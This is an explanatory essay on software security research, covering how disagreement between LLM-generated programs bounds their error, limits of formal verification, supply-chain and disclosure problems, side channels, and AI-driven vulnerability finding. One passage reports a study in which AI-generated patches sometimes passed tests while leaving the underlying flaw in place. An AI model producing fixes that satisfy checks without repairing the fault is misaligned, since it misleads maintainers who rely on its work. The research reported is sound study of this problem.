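They define a model's error E on a task as the probability that a program it generates gives the wrong output on a random input. Its incoherence I is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on the same random input. The proof that I is at most 2E takes two lines:

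1. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them differs from the correct output.
2. So P(the two differ) ≤ P(the first is wrong) + P(the second is wrong), which is I ≤ E + E = 2E.

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error is therefore at least 5%, and we can calculate this without knowing the right answers. If the task has exactly one correct output for each input, a disagreement always means that at least one program is wrong. Real tasks are often vaguer. Suppose a model writes `greet` twice, and one version rejects names longer than 16 bytes while the other shortens them. The two disagree on a 17-byte name, but both may be acceptable if the task doesn't specify how to handle long names.

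Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models on short Python tasks, 426 from the MBPP benchmark and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, and the researchers made 1,000 random comparisons between them. The comparisons revealed a disagreement in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by error (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). For GPT-4o on MBPP, generating more programs per task raised the detection rate from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, but it also raised the cost from about $2 to $44.

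However, agreement between the programs doesn't establish correctness, because the inequality only gives a lower bound on the error. If every program makes the same mistake, the incoherence is zero, but the error can be as high as 100%. In the experiment, on the MBPP tasks where 1,000 comparisons showed no disagreement, the programs still gave a wrong output 19% of the time, compared with 30% across all tasks. Unclear task descriptions may account for some of these errors. By the formula for clean runs, 1,000 comparisons without a disagreement limit the incoherence of the ten programs to 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the error can be many times larger.

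The problem was worst for two of the most accurate models, as their results on HumanEval show:

| Model | Error | Incoherence | Share of faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% |

The two Claude models made few errors but tended to repeat them in every program. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate and varied much more, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Shared mistakes are a particular worry for security because if all ten versions of `greet` lack the length check, they agree on every ordinary name.

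### Proof or counterexample

In a short solo essay from 2025, Böhme argues that nobody can guarantee that a software system is free of security flaws. One of his reasons is that defenders don't know all the properties a system needs. For example, modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and executing them in advance. Researchers later found that attackers can infer secrets such as cryptographic keys from small differences in timing. A proof that didn't require constant timing would not have ruled out this attack.

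His other reason is that a proof is about a model of the system, while an attacker targets the actual machine. A flaw disclosed in 2023 caused some AMD processors to leak data handled by basic operations such as `memcpy`, even across virtual machines. On such a processor, `greet` could leak a name even after a programmer had fixed the function and proved it safe.

Böhme concludes that security is a matter of degree, and measures it by what a successful attack costs. If a company offers a large reward for an attack and nobody claims it, he takes the size of the reward as a lower bound on the system's security, which assumes that enough capable people have tried. He wants defenders to treat every successful attack as a counterexample, find out why each existing defence missed it, and extend the defence to cover the most general version of the attack. Adding the missing line to `greet` repairs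 only that function. If a static analyser missed the flaw because `memcpy` was not on its list of dangerous functions, its developers should add `memcpy` and similar functions, so that the tool reports the same mistake in other programs.

This advice is sensible, but it provides no assurance by itself. Böhme hopes that defences will improve until nobody can find a counterexample with reasonable effort. That depends on defenders generalising from known flaws faster than attackers find new kinds, and he gives no evidence that they will. Defenders who learn from successful attacks must also suffer some of them, unless researchers find them first.

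The best argument for verification is that its guarantees also hold against attackers. A proof that `greet` never writes outside `name` covers every possible message, including those no honest sender would write, whereas three million clean runs do not. In 2022 Böhme called formal reasoning the only means to guarantee correctness for safety-critical programs. Brun and colleagues cite successes in daily use, with Airbus aircraft control systems using the verified compiler CompCert, and Firefox, Chrome and Android using verified cryptographic code.

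Verification takes a lot of work, which is the usual argument against it. CompCert needed roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler, and Amazon's storage team has verified only the critical components of its design. Brun and colleagues expect machines to take over this work, including writing the specifications, within five to ten years. Proofs are well suited to automation because a small checking program can reject a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote it.

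Both of Böhme's reasons would still apply if proofs became easy to produce. Brun and colleagues agree that a proof shows only that the code matches its specification, and that it has limited value if the specification is wrong or incomplete. A language model that misinterprets a request could produce a specification, a program and a proof that are consistent with one another but all reflect the same misreading, much as ten generated programs can share a mistake. One remedy they describe is TiCoder, which shows users sample inputs and outputs so they can say whether these are what they want. Programmers can also narrow the gap between the formal model and the machine, for instance by using a verified compiler, but they still have to assume that the processor behaves as modeled.

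Böhme's argument therefore rules out guaranteeing that a whole system is secure against every attack. It doesn't rule out proving one property under stated assumptions, which is all that careful practitioners of formal verification claim to do. For the repaired `greet`, they could claim that no message makes the function write outside `name`, as long as the compiler and the processor work as specified. The roadmap is closer to their position than the essay might suggest. Böhme and colleagues write that formal verification gives the highest level of guarantee for "certain classes of bugs", and they consider it already practical for checking access rules in the cloud.

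## Supply chains, new kinds of flaw, resilience, teaching and law

A proof or statistical bound applies to one version of a program, and developers may replace that version the same day. In O8, Böhme and colleagues therefore want tools that analyse each change within minutes. A fuzzer can start from inputs saved from earlier runs, and a static analyser can recompute only the results the change affects.

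It is hard to work out what a change affects. Suppose again that the only caller of `greet` rejects messages longer than 21 bytes, so the copy can't overrun. If a developer raises that limit to 100, `greet` becomes vulnerable although nobody has edited it. A tool that checked only the edited line would miss the flaw, because the new limit looks harmless on its own. Following the change through the whole program would reveal the flaw, but might take the hours that analysing only the change was meant to save. Böhme and colleagues concede that techniques for analysing changes still lag behind those for whole programs.

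### Copied code and third-party components

Developers write only part of the software they ship. On connected devices, third-party components can make up 90 to 99% of the code. The usual safeguard is software composition analysis, in which a tool lists these components and looks them up in databases of known vulnerabilities.

Many tools take the list from the files in which developers declare their dependencies. If a programmer pastes `greet` from a forum, it won't appear in those files. Clone detectors search for copies by comparing code, but a language model may rename the variables, replace `memcpy` with a loop and mix in lines from elsewhere. O9 calls for new ways to trace such snippets. Their origin matters a great deal for copyright but less for security, because the missing length check is dangerous wherever it came from, and a tool that detects the flaw itself doesn't need to trace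 the snippet.

O10 is about determining whether a flawed component makes a product vulnerable. Suppose `greet` belongs to a popular library and its flaw has a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. A thermostat includes the library but never calls `greet`, a doorbell calls it only after rejecting long messages, and a camera passes it messages straight from the network. A composition tool prints the same warning for all three, though only the camera is vulnerable.

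Static analysis can clear the thermostat by showing that no path leads to `greet`. Clearing the doorbell requires reasoning about lengths, which fast analysers skip. For the camera, the best evidence would be a network message that triggers the overrun in the finished product. Böhme and colleagues found a notable lack of techniques for producing such a message. The systems in DARPA's contest produced inputs that triggered flaws they had to find themselves. Doing this for a published flaw should be easier because its location is known, but a failed attempt would not clear the product.

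Some attacks bypass the product's source code. An attacker can take over a maintainer's account, tamper with the server that compiles the program, or publish a malicious package whose name is one letter away from a popular one. O11 therefore covers every stage from writing code to maintaining it. O14 adds pre-trained models, training data and cloud services to the list of dependencies. A provider can change its cloud service without notice, so developers may be relying on software that differs from what they tested.

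All these tools depend on good vulnerability data. In O15, Böhme and colleagues write that no standardised, machine-readable format exists for details such as the affected versions, the patch or a proof of the flaw, but this claim was already too strong in 2024. The OSV format, which Google introduced in 2021 for open-source software, records which version or code change introduced a flaw and which one fixed it, and can label links to fixes and evidence. The CVE programme's record format lists affected versions and lets contributors tag a link as a patch or an exploit.

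The rest of O15 is more convincing. Both formats let contributors leave out the patch and the proof, and neither tracks a flaw into copied or compiled code. The Linux kernel's team assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies, while other projects never request one, so the number of CVEs in a product's components is a poor measure of its security. Böhme and colleagues also want repeated studies of whole ecosystems (O12) and fairer tests of composition tools (O16), which researchers have mostly tried on popular open-source projects.

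### Why known flaws stay open

A maintainer's fix protects nobody until the products that use the component adopt it, and O13 is about speeding up that adoption. Maintainers can add the fix to older versions that people still use. Developers can remove components they don't need. They can also run the old and new versions side by side and return to the old one if the update fails, though returning to it brings back the vulnerability.

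Updates sometimes break working software. Even the one-line fix to `greet` could, because it rejects 17-byte names, some of which may have worked before because the extra byte happened to land in unused memory.

Since the roadmap appeared, AI has made it much faster to find flaws, and people can't check and repair them at the same pace. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the open-source flaws that its models have found, many of them through Project Glasswing, a programme it started in April 2026. The figures for 2 November 2026 were:

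| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

About seven in eight of the reported flaws therefore had no released fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck that counts only 217 fixes. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), that figure covers findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The 629 figure is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of its analysis.

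Part of the backlog exists because Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries between September and November, which left maintainers little time to deal with them. But many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, checked 34 of the 45 reports he received, according to Poireault. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may receive a higher share of valid reports.

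Generated patches could shorten the queue if maintainers could trust them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two AI models to repair six complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing the program's normal behavior. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The researchers chose difficult cases, so results on ordinary flaws may be better. The systems in DARPA's contest, for instance, repaired most of the planted flaws they found.

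Patching can also take a system down. In November 2026 an internal network of the US National Security Agency was disrupted for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) attributes this to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the same explanation. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. AI had reportedly helped to find the flaws in PHP. The outage illustrates why an administrator might hesitate to install a patch in a hurry, though a single case doesn't show how often patches fail.

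### After memory safety

In O19, Böhme and colleagues expect attackers to turn to other flaws as memory errors become rare. Their main evidence comes from Android, where memory errors fell from 76% to 35% of vulnerabilities after developers adopted Rust, a memory-safe language, for new code.

Memory errors' share of Android's flaws has kept falling, to below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall just because other flaws multiplied. By Google's count, Android's Rust code has a thousandth as many memory errors for its size as its C and C++ code. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because Google chose which parts to write in Rust, but that choice is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

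Android is a favourable case because one company decides how its programmers write new code. Elsewhere memory errors remain common. They make up about two-thirds of the roughly 95 CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard, many of them in long-established C and C++ projects. That share partly reflects which projects Anthropic searched and how easily a sanitizer confirms a memory error. The other third is closer to what O19 predicts. It includes two flaws that a memory-safe language alone would not prevent. One lets an attacker gain administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. The other lets an attacker forge a security certificate for any website and fool programs that use the wolfSSL library.

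Injection is the best-known flaw of this other kind. Suppose a program looks up customers by inserting a typed name between single quotation marks in a database command. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database reads it as the end of the name and may execute the rest of the text as a command. The programmer can validate the input (reject anything in the wrong format) or sanitize it (rewrite it into a safe form). The rules quickly become complicated, because rejecting every name with a quotation mark would exclude customers named O'Brien.

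According to O20, programmers also tend to scatter these checks across a program without writing down the intended policy, and the checks themselves can contain vulnerabilities. Anthropic's list includes such a vulnerability in TYPO3, a system for managing websites, whose HTML sanitizer let an attacker store malicious code in a page.

### Measuring a leak

O21 is about programs that reveal secrets through their behaviour. Under the strictest rule, noninterference, nothing an outsider can observe may depend on the secret. A program that checks a PIN has to break this rule because its answer depends on the PIN, so it is more useful to ask how much each answer reveals.

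If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the attacker starts with log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits, of uncertainty. A wrong guess leaves 9,999 possibilities and so reveals log₂(10,000/9,999), or about 0.00014 bits. A correct guess reveals all 13.29 bits, but it happens only once in 10,000 attempts. The average leak from one guess is

(9,999/10,000) × 0.00014 + (1/10,000) × 13.29 ≈ 0.0015 bits

If the program instead compares one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to answer for each correct leading digit. An attacker who measures the time can therefore learn how many leading digits are right. The first guess now leaks about 0.52 bits on average, roughly 350 times as much as before. The attacker can then work out the PIN digit by digit in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

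This is a side channel. Böhme and colleagues suggest that tools construct such attacks automatically and measure a leak's severity by the length of the attack, with a shorter attack meaning a worse leak. The obvious fix is to compare all four digits every time, but a compiler may remove the later comparisons to save time because they can't change the answer. The analyst therefore has to check the compiled program as well.

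### Assume breach

Böhme and colleagues want designers to "assume breach", which means expecting attackers to get in and limiting the damage they can do. They reject the common practice among companies of treating a system as secure once its known vulnerabilities are fixed. Their position fits Böhme's own argument that nobody can guarantee a system free of flaws.

The main technique in O26 is to divide a program into compartments. If `greet` runs in a separate operating-system process, an attacker who exploits it controls only that process and can't directly read data held in another, such as encryption keys. Böhme and colleagues describe the overhead of separate processes as huge, in both computation and maintenance. The processes can't simply share variables, so programmers must write code to pass data between them, and every exchange takes time.

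Barriers with lower overhead are becoming available. WebAssembly, a format for compiled code, can confine a C component to its own area of memory with relatively low overhead. An overrun in `greet` could still corrupt other data in that area, and the component could still return a false result, so the rest of the program shouldn't trust its results. Some processors can also restrict which memory a piece of code may use. The roadmap gives no overhead measurements for any of these options, and says researchers still have to test how well the hardware features work as security barriers.

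Barriers can have flaws too. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in Firecracker, which isolates virtual machines. The flaw allowed access to memory outside the permitted area on the host computer. Another flaw, in the container tool runc, let a container write to the host's files.

This complicates O25, the question of how to judge a design's resilience before anyone builds it. If two layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through both. If both layers rely on the same flawed library, one in ten could get through. A designer therefore has to know what the layers have in common, including any software from the supply chain.

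### Chains of small flaws

O27 and O28 deal with behaviours that look harmless on their own. With a stack canary in place, the overrun in `greet` usually crashes the program, because the attacker doesn't know the canary's secret value. Suppose another function in the same program sometimes returns a few bytes of leftover memory, which a developer might consider a cosmetic bug. If those bytes include the secret value, the attacker can get past the canary and may gain control of the program.

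Researchers use the term "weird machine" for a program whose unintended behaviours can be combined like instructions. Böhme and colleagues want tools that search for dangerous sequences of these behaviours, then identify the repairs that would block the most sequences. The search grows quickly with sequence length, since twenty behaviours can form 8,000 sequences of three steps and 3.2 million of five. The behaviours may also belong to different layers, such as the firmware, the operating system and the application, whose developers made slightly different assumptions about the other layers.

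Chains of flaws also make it risky to rank each flaw separately. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since late October 2026. That is a sensible response to a flood of reports, but it may show attackers the flaw they need to complete a chain before a fix is ready.

### Clouds, physical machines and classrooms

Distributed systems (O22) are hard to analyse because machines join and leave while the system runs, and there is often no central program to test. Cars and robots (O24) can break during physical tests, while simulations depend on assumptions about the surroundings that may be false.

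The outlook is better for access rules in the cloud (O23), where formal verification already works on systems of practical size. Users find it hard to write down what the rules should allow, so Böhme and colleagues propose comparing versions of the rules. A tool could list everyone who would gain access to customer records under the new version, and the administrator would only have to decide whether they intended that change.

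Böhme and colleagues want students to take a mandatory security course (O29) and practice with security tools in ordinary software engineering courses (O30). Students would run static analysis while writing code, during automated builds and in code review, and would learn about the dangers of generated code. Böhme and colleagues also report great success with "security champions", employees who receive continuing security training within their companies, but give no figures.

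### What the law requires

The roadmap cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as a proposal, but the act became law in late 2024. It covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. *Position* (Arzt, Schreiber and Appelt, 2024) lists its main requirements: manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates that install automatically by default, and draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components.

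Under the Act's timetable, these requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. As of December 2026, manufacturers' main duty is reporting, which began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will make O10 a legal question. The maker of the doorbell would need evidence that attackers can't reach the flaw in `greet`. Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, so the ban's effect will depend heavily on how closely regulators examine that evidence. The SBOM will be of limited help because the Act only requires it to cover top-level dependencies. It can omit the components inside those, and it would normally miss a pasted copy of `greet`. In O17, Böhme and his coauthors make a similar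 criticism of the tools that generate SBOMs, and add that few open-source projects publish one.

The United States, by contrast, has loosened its requirements. The 2021 executive order that the roadmap cites led to government-wide rules that required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices and allowed agencies to demand an SBOM. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew those rules and left each agency to set its own. Agencies can still require an SBOM in their contracts. For internet-connected medical devices, a federal statute has required manufacturers to submit one to the Food and Drug Administration since 2023.

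O31 also covers whether governments should regulate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. By custom, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and keeps it secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the maintainer prepares a fix. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) reports from the software company Red Hat that several independent groups using language models found the same flaw within one embargo period. Attackers can use the same models, so a law that fixed a long embargo could leave users exposed without their knowledge. A short embargo would put more pressure on maintainers who already have thousands of reports to work through.
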